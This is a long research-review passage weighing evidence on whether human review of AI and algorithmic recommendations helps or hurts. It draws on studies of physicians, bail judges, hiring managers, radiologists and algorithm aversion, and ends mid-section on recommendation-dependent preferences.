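Each additional year of progress in the models cut the time people spent per task by about 8 percent. People may therefore have taken much of the benefit as saved time, especially since they earned nothing extra for raising an answer from 5 points to 6 or 7.

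In some kinds of work, assisted grades do rise with more powerful models. In an earlier paper on translation, Merali (2024) had 300 professional translators complete 1,800 tasks with one of 13 models or with none. A tenfold increase in computing power raised their grades by 0.18 standard deviations and their speed by 12.3 percent. The gains were four times as large for less skilled translators. Translators may find it easier than consultants to see that the AI's version is better than their own, but the experiments didn't test this.

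### How too much trust can cancel out a better AI

Qi and Wang (2026) show mathematically how a better AI could reduce what a person and an AI achieve together, in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*. In their model, a worker spends a fixed time t₀ setting up each project. The AI then attempts the project and succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−αs), where s is the AI's scale and α is how well scale translates into success on this kind of work.

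The worker next spends time t checking the output. If it is wrong, she repairs it with probability 1 − e^(−t). A project fails only if both the AI and the worker fail, so it succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−αs−t). With C hours available, she can take on C / (t + t₀) projects, and the number she can expect to succeed is

C(1 − e^(−αs−t)) / (t + t₀)

More checking makes each project more likely to succeed but leaves time for fewer projects. The worker knows s, since she can see which model she has, but she may be wrong about α. She chooses the checking time that would give the most successes if her belief about α were true.

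Suppose setup takes an hour, an hour of checking repairs 63 percent of wrong outputs, and the worker has 100 hours. She thinks that α is about 2.4 times as high as it is. Solving the model for AIs of increasing scale gives these results:

| AI succeeds alone | Worker believes | Checking per project | Projects attempted | Projects that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 69 minutes | 47 | 32 |
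| 13% | 29% | 37 minutes | 62 | 33 |
| 25% | 50% | none | 100 | 25 |
| 50% | 81% | none | 100 | 50 |

When the AI's success rate rises from 13 to 25 percent, the worker stops checking, and the number of successful projects falls from 33 to 25, which is fewer than she would have completed with no AI. If she had known the AI's true success rate, she would have checked each project for about 43 minutes and completed about 37 successfully. The number rises again in the last row because she has already stopped checking, so any further improvement in the AI increases the number of successful projects.

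Qi and Wang prove that a dip like this occurs whenever the worker overestimates the AI by a large enough factor. If she judges the AI accurately or underestimates it, her total never falls as the AI improves. But if she underestimates it, she gains less than she could because she spends too long checking.

The paper contains no data on actual workers. Its main assumption favors reviewers, because it holds that checking can correct errors but never introduces them, which makes the false-override rate always zero. The model therefore cannot show when overrides do harm. Its losses come from too little review, which is the danger that supporters of human oversight usually worry about.

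It does suggest another way to read Merali's flat grades. Even a worker with accurate beliefs checks less as the AI improves, and the formula implies that a smaller share of her projects succeeds while the total number of successes rises. In the example, the share falls from 68 percent with no AI to 63 percent with the AI that succeeds a quarter of the time. Someone paid by the task might reasonably make that trade, so flat or falling quality per task doesn't prove that people use AI badly. It is still a problem for an organization that cares most about the quality of each decision, as a court or hospital should.

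### Physicians and language models

In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues ran the best-known medical comparison, published as *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024). They randomly assigned 50 American physicians to diagnose written cases using either their usual reference sources or those sources plus GPT-4. For each case, physicians listed three possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, a final diagnosis and the next steps. Graders scored the whole answer without knowing which group it came from.

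Physicians had a median score of 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92 percent. The scores measure the quality of reasoning as well as the diagnosis, so 92 percent is not the share of patients GPT-4 diagnosed correctly. GPT-4 alone scored an estimated 16 percentage points higher than physicians without it, but that estimate has a wide confidence interval, from 2 to 30 points, and GPT-4's result comes from only three runs through six cases.

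It is still unclear why physicians gained so little from GPT-4. One possible reason is that the researchers had refined their instructions to the model beforehand, whereas eight of the 50 physicians had never used a language model. Physicians may also have stuck to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) points out that the trial didn't test any of these explanations.

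*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), a later trial, changed how physicians worked with the model. It gave 70 physicians the same kind of written cases and a customized version of GPT-4. Some consulted it from the start. Others first answered by themselves, and the program then compared their answer with its own, pointed out disagreements and commented on both answers. Physicians pasted the case into the program, so they needed little skill at writing prompts.

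Physicians who consulted the AI first scored 85 percent on average, and those who consulted it second scored 82 percent, compared with 75 percent for physicians with conventional resources. The AI alone scored 87 percent according to the paper's results section and 90 percent according to its abstract. The paper doesn't describe either figure as significantly different from the assisted physicians' scores. A better procedure seems to have closed most of the gap that Goh and colleagues found, although a comparison across two trials can't prove this.

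When physicians saw the AI's opinion after giving their own, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The physicians and the AI together still did no better than the AI alone, even though physicians spent more than ten minutes on each case. One reason may be that the AI's opinion wasn't fully independent. Transcripts suggested that it drew on the physician's answer despite instructions to analyze the case by itself first.

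Both trials used the same six written cases, drawn from real patients. Other clinicians had already examined the patients, selected the relevant findings and written them up, so the physicians in the trials didn't do the part of the work in which they were most likely to learn something the AI didn't know. Goh and colleagues therefore warn against taking their result as support for AI diagnosis without physician oversight.

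Some newer trials that come closer to practice confirm that AI can help physicians. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), physicians included the right diagnosis in their top three in 75 percent of simulated consultations with AI and 65 percent without it. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 12.3 percentage points. The size of the benefit seems to vary with how the AI presents its advice. In a radiology experiment, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), a model's standard answer raised physicians' accuracy by 5.0 points and a list of possible diagnoses by 2.5 points, but neither gain was clearly different from zero. These studies compare physicians with and without AI, so they don't settle whether physicians using AI did better than the AI alone.

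*AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* (2026), a review of earlier research, describes 102,059 online primary-care visits in which clinicians chose a diagnosis from the AI's list 84.2 percent of the time. Because clinicians could see the list before they chose, the high agreement could mean that the AI was usually right, that clinicians tended to follow it, or both.

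The medical evidence for premise 1 is therefore strongest for reasoning about a case that someone else has written up. A commentary in a *BMJ* journal, *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), accepts that AI alone can outperform people with access to the same AI on complex medical reasoning, but notes that the studies showing this don't reflect the breadth of clinical practice, and calls for studies in live clinical settings. To test the argument against review, such a study would need to compare the AI's decisions with those of physicians who had seen its advice, and track the patients' outcomes.

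### Chess

Human-computer teams have a longer history in chess than in medicine. In *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World* (2025), the security specialist Bruce Schneier writes that for a while after a computer beat the world champion in 1997, a good player with a good computer could beat either one alone. He says only that this period ended "a few years ago", while Emanuel and his coauthors in *JAMA* put the end at 2017 or earlier. By their date, the teams' advantage lasted at most about 20 years.

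Schneier mentions the change in passing and cites no games, tournaments or ratings, which is thin evidence for such a popular example. Strong players also draw many of their games, so only a long series of matches could show that a team was slightly better or worse than its computer. The overall direction is probably right, since computers now play far better than any person, but it is uncertain when people stopped adding anything.

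Chess also favors the machine more than most work does. The player and the computer both see the whole board, so in the terms of Amin and colleagues' model, their evidence overlaps almost completely. The player can help only by knowing which positions the computer evaluates poorly, and that knowledge becomes less useful as the computer improves. Complementarity could last longer in medicine, where a physician can ask the patient another question or order a test, as long as the AI can't do the same.

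## How to tell a mistaken override from a different goal

In chess, the program is designed to win and the player wants to win, so a player who rejects a better move has made a mistake. A judge who jails a defendant whom a bail program would release may also be mistaken about how likely he is to miss court. But she may accept the program's estimate of that risk and jail him anyway, because she tolerates less risk than its designers did or because he has threatened a witness. The court's records look the same whether she misjudged the risk or had one of these other reasons.

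The distinction matters because the argument against review is that overrides make outcomes worse even by the reviewer's own measure. If a judge overrode the AI to protect a witness, a study that counts only missed court dates can't show that she failed. To test the argument on real decisions, researchers need to know what the reviewer was trying to achieve and what would have happened if she had decided otherwise, and records rarely contain either.

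### Unseen outcomes and omitted goals

A defendant in jail can't miss a court date, so court records show which releases were mistakes but not which detentions were. Suppose a program would release 1,000 defendants. A judge releases 800 of them, of whom 80 miss court, and jails the other 200. Following the program would have led to 80 missed dates (8 percent) if none of those 200 would have missed court, and 280 (28 percent) if all of them would have. The 10 percent rate among the 800 may not apply to the 200, because the judge jailed them over something that worried her, and she may have been right.

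In real data, the range can be too wide to be useful. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail decisions in an American city and tried both extreme assumptions about the missing outcomes. Depending on the assumption, between 0 and 98 percent of the judges did worse than the city's risk-scoring program. Employers have the same problem, since they never find out how well the applicants they rejected would have worked.

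The reviewer's goals are usually missing from the records too. In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2024) proves that researchers can then learn nothing about mistakes without further assumptions. Any pattern of decisions could come from a judge who predicts accurately if the judge's goals may depend on every recorded fact about a defendant, or if researchers assume nothing about what jailed defendants would have done if released. For example, a judge who releases people with long histories of missed court dates and jails people with none may be terrible at prediction, or she may care more about the liberty of people with long histories. The second explanation is absurd, but researchers can reject it only by assuming something about what judges want.

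### Comparing judges with a program at the same release rate

The bail study covers 37,855 cases that came before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's program gave points for facts such as age, prior convictions and pending charges, and converted the points into two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. It recommended jail for about 16 percent of defendants. Judges could disagree for any reason. They released 54 percent of the defendants the program would have jailed, and jailed 12 percent of those it would have released, counting people held because they couldn't pay bail.

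The law in this city gives bail judges a single purpose, which makes their goals easier to identify. They should release most defendants while keeping misconduct low, where misconduct means missing court or getting arrested again before the case ends. They may not, for instance, jail someone for refusing to admit guilt.

Judges who share this purpose can still disagree about how much risk to accept, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the program at her own release rate. If she released 80 percent of defendants, they estimated what the misconduct rate would have been if the court had released the 80 percent with the lowest risk scores. A judge who is stricter than the program but ranks defendants the same way would release the same people as the program would at her release rate, so the misconduct rates would be equal. If her misconduct rate is higher, she has chosen riskier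 people to release.

To estimate the program's misconduct rate, the researchers needed to know how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. The court runs day and night and its judges take turns, so people arrested at the same time and place are assigned to judges almost at random. The judges therefore see similar defendants, and the researchers can use the people a lenient judge released to estimate how those a strict judge jailed would have behaved. If one judge releases nearly everyone with a low risk score, the misconduct rate among those people is close to what the rate would be if all low-score defendants were released, including the ones her colleagues jailed.

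For some risk scores, no judge releases quite every defendant below the score, so the last step is to extrapolate. For a given score, Angelova and colleagues plotted each of the 62 judges by the share of defendants below it whom she released and the misconduct rate among those released. They then fitted a straight line to the points and extended it to a release rate of 100 percent. This gave a misconduct rate of 13.8 percent for the defendants whom the program recommended releasing and 14.7 percent for all defendants. They repeated the procedure for other scores to estimate the program's misconduct rate at every judge's release rate.

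Misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been under the program, an increase of about 15 percent. About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the program, and 10 percent did better. An estimated 69 percent did worse than if they had released the same share of defendants at random, but that figure is imprecise, with a margin of error of about 42 to 97 percent. Angelova and colleagues give the same 90 and 10 percent in the abstract of the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025, and again describe most judges' overrides as no better than random. The more detailed figures here come from the working paper.

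It seems strange that so many judges could do worse than chance. Released defendants had a misconduct rate of 15.9 percent, compared with an estimated 14.7 percent for all defendants. Since the judges released 83 percent of defendants, these figures imply that only about 9 percent of those jailed would have committed misconduct, which would mean the judges jailed the safer people. But the estimate for all defendants could be off by about two percentage points in either direction, which is enough to reverse this conclusion.

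The comparison with the program is more secure. When the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about the remaining defendants, at least 87 percent of judges still did worse than the program. That program was simple, and the share rose to 95 percent when judges were compared with a machine-learning model that used the same facts.

### What set the better judges apart

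Judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half, so the differences between them weren't just luck. The better judges overrode the program at least as often as the others, and for defendants with similar ages, records and charges. The two groups of judges were also similar in experience, politics, race and gender. Only a background in law enforcement clearly mattered. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges.

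To find the source of the difference, Angelova and colleagues built a model for each group that imitated the judges' decisions using only the facts available to the program. The two models performed almost identically, and slightly worse than the program. The better judges outperformed their model, probably because they gained from information the program lacked. The other judges did worse than their model, probably because they misused that kind of information.

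Judges in this court seldom got private information from meeting the defendant. They usually decided from a written report before a video hearing of less than five minutes, where they typically asked no questions. The report included facts that the program ignored, such as the defendant's address and a pretrial officer's warnings. The weaker judges were less willing than the better ones to release people who had no telephone or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They were also more willing to release people when an officer had noted an aggravating factor, which did predict misconduct.

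Other cases also influenced the weaker judges' decisions. After they heard the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed after such cases. Among the 28 judges who answered a survey, the better ones reported giving more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources, and less to race.

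These comparisons are rougher than the headline results because the data are too noisy to identify most individual judges as better or worse than the program. The "better" group therefore included any judge with more than about a 10 percent chance of beating it. As a group, these judges beat the program by 1.5 points. But they were also 9.3 percentage points more likely to set drug and alcohol conditions for the people they released, and 12.8 points more likely to require supervision. If treatment and supervision make people behave better, some of these judges' success may have come from those conditions rather than from predicting who was risky. An automated system that only chose between release and jail would lose that benefit.

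### Whether the judges wanted something else

A judge who cares mostly about violence might look unskilled in a study that counts a missed court date as heavily as an assault. Angelova and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis for missed court dates alone, for new arrests alone and for violent arrests alone, and got similar results. When they weighted each offense by its estimated cost to society, 91 percent of judges did worse than the program.

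The weaker judges didn't seem to be giving up accuracy for racial fairness either. Judges who were more accurate than the program also tended to have smaller racial gaps in release among defendants who posed the same risk. When the researchers divided defendants by race, age, education or seriousness of the charge, at least 74 percent of judges did worse than the program within every group, so a preference such as leniency toward young defendants couldn't explain the result.

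Checks like these can detect only goals that relate to something on record. Suppose a judge releases single mothers whenever she can, because jail would send their children into care. If these mothers miss court more often than average, she will do worse than the program, and none of the checks would show why. Angelova and colleagues reply that the law forbids bail judges to pursue such goals, so she has still done her legal task worse. That is a reasonable standard for a court, but it measures the judge by the legislature's goals instead of her own. The result therefore supports the argument against review only for judges who accept the law's purpose as their own.

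Rambachan's test gives judges much more benefit of the doubt. It allows a judge to have any private information and to make any trade-off between jail and missed court dates, including one that depends on certain facts about the defendant, such as race and age. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, applied the test to the 25 judges who heard the most cases in New York between November 2008 and November 2013, a total of 243,118 cases. The test is about release decisions in general, not overrides of a program's advice.

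Within a group of the same race and age, though, the judge must care only about who will come back to court. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 40 percent of the Black defendants over 25 whom she releases despite a high recorded risk miss court, while at most 30 percent of the lower-risk defendants she jails from the same group would have missed court if released. Then she has released the wrong people, and no goal or private fact that the test allows can explain it. The upper limit for jailed defendants comes from the decisions of more lenient judges, which can be used because judges in New York are also assigned almost at random.

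At least 20 percent of the judges failed the test because they treated defendants at very high and very low risk too much alike. The other judges may have been poor predictors too, since passing means only that some combination of goals and private information could account for a judge's decisions. A judge can pass Rambachan's test and still do worse than a program would, so the 20 percent doesn't contradict the 90 percent in the other city.

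Even this test can misclassify a different goal as an error. Rambachan and Ludwig mention family circumstances, which a judge may learn about in court but which are missing from the data. If a defendant's circumstances make him more likely to miss court and also make jail more harmful, a judge may sensibly release him, but the test would classify the release as an error.

### Managers who hire against a test

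An employer can avoid some of this difficulty, because a manager is supposed to pursue the firm's goals and not her own. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) examines 15 firms that gave an online test to applicants for low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-center work. The test rated 48 percent of applicants green (high potential), 32 percent yellow and 20 percent red. Managers saw the ratings but could hire whomever they liked.

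Hoffman and colleagues judged the hires mainly by how long they stayed. Turnover was expensive for these firms because the median worker left after 99 days and spent the first several weeks in paid training. Introducing the test made workers stay about 25 percent longer, so the ratings evidently contained useful information.

The researchers then examined about 91,000 hires by 445 managers. They counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or a red applicant while a green or yellow one did. They divided this count by the largest number of exceptions the manager could have made with the same applicants and number of jobs. On average, managers made 22 percent of the possible exceptions. Managers who made few exceptions (the 10th percentile) hired workers who stayed about 15 percent longer than those hired by managers who made many (the 90th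 percentile). If managers had made exceptions only when they had information the test didn't capture, those who made more exceptions should have hired better workers.

The outcomes of some passed-over applicants could also be observed, because managers sometimes hired them in a later month. Green applicants hired after being passed over stayed about 14 percent longer than the red applicants whom managers had chosen ahead of them. They stayed 4 percent longer than the yellow applicants chosen ahead of them, a difference that could be due to chance.

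The managers probably weren't knowingly choosing people who would leave sooner but work harder. The researchers also had data on tasks completed per hour for about 62,000 workers at six of the firms, and managers who made more exceptions didn't hire faster workers. The estimate was slightly negative and close to zero.

The design is weaker than the bail study's in one respect, because nobody assigned applicants to managers at random. Hoffman and colleagues also couldn't see job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all turned her down would seem to have overridden the test. They got similar results when they used only groups with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this was less likely to happen.

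The study doesn't separate mistakes from different goals. A manager who is overconfident about her interviews and one who prefers people who share her hobbies both count as biased in its model. The distinction hardly matters to the firm, which loses money either way. It does matter for the claim that overriding the AI makes outcomes worse by the reviewer's own measure, because the second manager may be getting what she wants.

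### A trial in which the algorithm did worse

A randomized trial by Kosuke Imai, James Greiner and colleagues in Dane County, Wisconsin, seems to contradict the bail study. A judge received a risk assessment in some randomly selected cases and not in others. *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2024) reports that the assessment didn't significantly improve the accuracy of decisions about cash bail, and that the algorithm alone would have been less accurate than the judge. The first finding fits *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, which concludes that such aids have had modest effects or none on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

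Random assignment makes the comparison between judges with and without the assessment especially reliable. It helps less in evaluating the algorithm alone, because the algorithm would have released some defendants on whom the judge imposed cash bail, and nobody knows what they would have done without cash bail. Those outcomes are missing here as in any other study, so the trial can only estimate a range for the algorithm's errors.

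The algorithms and courts were different. The mid-Atlantic city had built its program for its own defendants and updated it several times, whereas Dane County used a standard instrument designed for many places. A judge who hears from lawyers on both sides also has more private information than one who decides from a report.

The measure of error may matter even more. Imai and colleagues judged the algorithm by its own recommendations, and they counted both needless cash bail and misconduct after release as errors. Angelova and colleagues moved the program's cutoff until it released as many people as the judge did. A program that ranks defendants well but recommends jail too readily could fail the one comparison and pass the other. Here is an invented example with 100 defendants, 15 of whom would miss court if released:

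| Policy | Jailed | Needlessly jailed | Missed court dates | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 10 | 8 | 13 | 21 |
| Program at its own cutoff | 30 | 22 | 7 | 29 |
| Program at the judge's release rate | 10 | 6 | 11 | 17 |
| Release everyone | 0 | 0 | 15 | 15 |

The program makes more errors than the judge when it uses its own cutoff and fewer when it uses hers. If that is what happened in Wisconsin, the court could have benefited from adjusting the cutoff, and the judge would have been right to distrust the recommendations as they stood. The last row shows the problem with counting all errors equally. Because most defendants come back, releasing everyone produces the fewest errors, so an unweighted count favors whoever is more lenient.

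If a missed court date is three times as bad as a needless detention, the ranking changes again. The judge's weighted errors then add up to 47, and the program's add up to 43 at its own cutoff, so the program is better even without any adjustment. The data don't determine the right weight, so someone has to decide how bad a needless detention is compared with a missed court date.

### Goals that remain in dispute

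In a 2022 draft of the paper, Rambachan estimated what would happen if an algorithm replaced the New York judges who had failed the test. He scored outcomes by a weighted average of missed court dates and detentions, under the worst assumptions about unseen outcomes that the data allowed. Replacing these judges only for defendants at very high or very low risk, where their mistakes occurred, never made the score worse and improved it by up to 20 percent. Replacing them in every case could improve the score or make it up to 25 percent worse, depending on the weights. People who disagree about the weights could therefore accept the same estimates and still disagree about whether to automate all of these decisions.

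Bail is also an unusually simple case, since the law names one purpose. Angelova and colleagues point out that a judge passing sentence or a college choosing its students may pursue several purposes at once, and that risk-scoring programs often cover only some of them. A judge who gives a young man a shorter sentence than his risk score suggests may be thinking about what the man deserves. Some reasons for keeping a judge involved, such as legitimacy and accountability, don't concern the outcomes of individual cases.

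Reviewers may also have goals that they wouldn't defend in public. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright) used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases and not in others. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent. Albright found this pattern consistent with recommendations changing how much a judge stands to lose from a decision. For example, a judge who releases someone on a program's advice might be able to share the blame if that person commits a crime. If so, some judges who override advice to release may be protecting themselves. Even if that works, few would accept it as the purpose of bail, so these overrides would still fail by the standard the judges profess.

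Goals are hardest to study when a reviewer discovers them only while deciding a case. Suppose a judge has always said that bail is about getting people back to court. Then she reads that a defendant is the only person looking after his disabled brother, and she realizes that this matters to her too. She releases him against the program's advice, and he misses his court date. Her decision was a mistake by the goal she stated before the case, but it may not have been one by the goals she has now.

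Researchers can't simply accept the later statement, because a judge who made an ordinary mistake could also claim afterward to have discovered a new goal. A court could ask judges to write down their reasons before the outcome is known, then check whether they apply those reasons consistently. A judge who releases one caregiver and jails the next three in similar circumstances probably wasn't acting on a concern for caregivers. If she releases all four, her concern is more likely to be real, but researchers can't use missed court dates to determine whether the court should share it.

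## Why people override in the wrong cases, and when they override in the right ones

In an experiment, researchers can avoid most of the problem of hidden goals by setting the goal in advance. If they pay people for accurate forecasts, someone who replaces a better forecast with a worse one has made a mistake by a measure she agreed to. These experiments bear on premise 2, the claim that reviewers can't tell well enough which of the AI's recommendations are wrong. They also suggest several reasons why reviewers can't, which call for different remedies.

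### Radiologists and a more accurate AI

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays of past patients from Stanford University's healthcare system. For each X-ray, the radiologists estimated the probability that the patient had a certain condition and said whether they would recommend treatment or a follow-up. The main results cover two broad conditions, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

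An AI trained on 224,316 X-rays also gave a probability for each condition, using only the image. Radiologists read some X-rays without help, some with the AI's predictions, some with the patient's clinical history (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), and some with both. Sixty-eight of them read the same X-rays with and without the AI, so the researchers could see how its prediction changed a radiologist's judgment of a particular case.

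Many of these conditions have no definitive test, so the experiment measured accuracy against the average judgment of five experienced chest specialists who read every X-ray. A radiologist who was right when the specialists were wrong would therefore count as mistaken, although the results held up under several other ways of setting the standard.

The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. Accuracy here is the chance of assigning a higher probability of the condition to an X-ray that shows it than to one that doesn't. The AI scored 0.85, where guessing would score 0.5. An ideal combination of the AI's prediction and the radiologist's own reading would have scored 0.88, so the radiologists' readings contained useful information that the AI's predictions lacked.

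When radiologists saw the AI's predictions, the gap between their probability estimates and the AI's shrank by about 18 percent, but on average they became no more accurate. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, cut their average error by 4 percent.

The average showed little change because two opposite effects offset each other. Seeing the AI's prediction made radiologists more accurate when it gave a condition a probability close to zero, but less accurate when it was unsure and gave a probability in the middle of the range. A perfectly rational radiologist would not have lost accuracy from seeing the prediction.

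### How an unsure prediction misleads

Agarwal and colleagues looked for the mistake by estimating how radiologists combined the AI's prediction with their own reading. They measured evidence in log-odds, a scale on which independent pieces of evidence simply add up. The model that fit best was roughly

log-odds of her answer = 0.88 × (log-odds from her own reading) + 0.26 × (the AI's evidence)

Here the AI's evidence is how far its prediction differs, in log-odds, from the share of all patients who have the condition. A rational radiologist would give both terms a weight of 1 and count only the part of the AI's evidence that was new to her. The radiologists instead gave the AI too little weight and treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. The second mistake is a form of the correlation neglect in Amin and colleagues' model.

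Suppose that 10 percent of patients have a cloudy area in the lungs. The formula then gives these results for three invented cases:

| Her own reading | AI's prediction | Her answer with the AI | What she should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 40% | Stay at 30% if the AI relied on the same shadow |
| 60% | 30% | 67% | Go down if the AI usually gives such X-rays more than 30% |
| 30% | 2% | 23% | Go down much further |

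In the first case, she counts the same shadow as evidence twice. In the second, she adjusts her estimate in the wrong direction. A prediction of 30 percent is alarming for an average patient, but she already knows that this X-ray looks suspicious, so a prediction of only 30 percent should make her worry less. In the third case, she adjusts her estimate in the right direction after the AI's confident prediction, but not nearly enough.

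The real data follow this pattern. When the AI's prediction was between 20 and 60 percent, radiologists who saw it gave higher probabilities than they had without it, whereas rational updating would have lowered them. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that treating their own reading and the AI's as independent led radiologists to adjust in the wrong direction in 22.5 percent of assessments. Seeing the AI's prediction raised their average error in those assessments by 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1. In another 25.1 percent, they moved in the right direction but not too far, and their error fell by 0.095. In the remaining half, where they might have moved too far, it rose by 0.032. Weighted by each group's share of assessments, these changes almost cancel out.

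Giving the AI too little weight can't explain the harm by itself, because someone who moves too little toward the right answer still ends up closer to it. Radiologists also weren't simply afraid to rule out a disease, since they lowered their probability estimates when the AI was confident that a condition was absent.

Radiologists working alone did better than the AI in the cases where it was unsure, so their judgment was most useful there. But seeing the AI's opinion also did the most damage in those cases. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that in most cases either the AI or the radiologist should decide alone.

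In an interview with Krass (2025), *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them*, Moehring suggests training people to combine probabilities better, or training the AI to focus on information that the human isn't already using. The second approach might produce an AI that is less accurate alone but more useful to a radiologist.

The experiment doesn't show that these mistakes are inevitable. The AI was an image classifier first described in 2019, and the radiologists had little time to learn how it behaved. About 48 percent of them still improved with its help. Neither experience nor accuracy without the AI reliably predicted who would improve. However, Martin's *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026), a reanalysis of the data, found larger gains among radiologists who judged their own skill more accurately.

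### Overconfidence and algorithm aversion

Moehring and his colleagues found a different mistake in an experiment with fact-checkers. An AI gave the probability that a statement was true, and people sometimes overrode it even when its confidence was 95 percent. Moehring tells Krass that the fact-checkers mainly overestimated how much they knew, while the radiologists judged their own evidence fairly well but underestimated the AI's. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* also found that people gave AI advice too little weight.

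The two mistakes look the same in a record of overrides, but they need different remedies. Showing the fact-checkers how often they were wrong might help them, whereas the radiologists would need to learn how often the AI was right. But evidence of an algorithm's accuracy can also make people less willing to use it, because a complete record includes its errors.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, tested this in five experiments. In the first, 361 people acted as a business school's admissions officer. They used facts such as test scores and work experience to forecast how well students had done compared with their classmates. A statistical model forecast the same outcomes from the same facts. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.53 with the students' actual success, compared with 0.16 for people's.

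Some participants first went through 15 practice forecasts with feedback. One group saw the model's results, another saw their own, and a third saw both. A control group had no practice. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for the next ten students.

People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. The control group rated its confidence in the model at 3.04 out of 5, but those who had watched it make forecasts rated theirs at 2.49. Seeing their own, larger errors didn't significantly reduce people's confidence in themselves. Across the five experiments, 83 percent of those who saw both sets of results saw the model do better, yet this group was among the least likely to choose it.

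Dietvorst and colleagues call this algorithm aversion. It also appeared when people chose between the model and a stranger's forecasts, so it isn't simply vanity. Participants tended to think that algorithms are better at avoiding obvious mistakes and weighing facts consistently, but that humans are better at learning from mistakes and spotting exceptions. To someone who believes this, a visible error by the model looks like one a person would have caught. A person would catch the broken leg in Meehl's example, but not most of the ordinary errors in forecasting students' success.

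Participants in the experiments accepted or rejected the model for all ten students at once, so the results don't measure individual overrides. But they suggest why an organization can't rely on a good track record to make its staff trust an AI. A judge who remembers one notorious release that the bail program recommended may discount the hundreds that went well.

Aversion to an AI can fade with use. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, tracked more than 100,000 scans read by nearly 400 radiologists while a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. At first, radiologists rejected 30 percent of the clots it flagged. By the second year, they rejected 12 percent. Some may have learned that the AI was usually right, and others may have developed automation bias. The rate of agreement can't distinguish the two, and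 patients' mortality didn't change.

### The wish to keep a say

People also seem to want some part in a decision, even a small one. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) asked 288 people to forecast 20 high school students' percentile ranks on a math test from nine facts about each student. Participants could use a model whose forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

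When people had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all, only 32 percent chose to use them. The share was 76 percent when people could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73 percent when they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts. Those who could adjust by up to 10 percentiles changed the forecasts by only 4.7 percentiles on average. In a later experiment, tightening the limit on adjustments hardly affected how many people chose the model.

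The people who could make changes also forecast more accurately than those who couldn't, because more of them chose to use the model. Their adjustments may well have made its forecasts slightly worse, but that loss of accuracy was smaller than the gain from using the model instead of forecasting alone.

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, used the same task but did not let people forecast alone, so their experiment shows the effect of the adjustments more clearly. For each block of five students, the 292 participants chose between the model's forecasts and another person's. The researchers had selected forecasts that were almost identical from the two sources, and told participants that both sources were equally accurate on average. One group had to use the forecasts they received as their answers, while the other could change them as much as they liked.

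People chose the algorithm 66 percent of the time when they couldn't change its forecasts, so they showed no general aversion to it. Letting them adjust the forecasts raised that share by 7 percentage points, but it also raised the average error from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles. That loss of accuracy was small, even though people changed 63 percent of the forecasts.

People also adjusted the wrong forecasts. Sele and Chugunova counted an error as large if the forecast was at least 26 percentiles off, as the worst quarter of forecasts were. People adjusted 60 percent of these forecasts and 64 percent of the others. When they adjusted a forecast, they changed it by an average of 9.6 percentiles if the error was large and 11.3 if it was smaller.

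A fairly simple explanation is that participants had only the nine facts the model had already used. When a student with a discouraging profile does brilliantly on the test, nothing in the profile shows the participant that the model's forecast is badly wrong. Participants also received no feedback, and most were students rather than experts. The experiment is strong evidence for premise 2 when reviewers have no private information, but much weaker evidence when they do.

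Whether an organization should let people adjust a model's forecasts depends partly on whether they would use the model otherwise. If they would refuse, a limited right to adjust the forecasts is probably worth the small loss in accuracy. If the organization can simply adopt the model's forecasts, that right only makes the forecasts less accurate.

### Useful overrides that fear suppresses

Reviewers who have private information may be reluctant to act on it. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a judge for whom a mistake is worse if she went against a program's advice than if she followed it. She might face an audit or public criticism, or just feel more regret.

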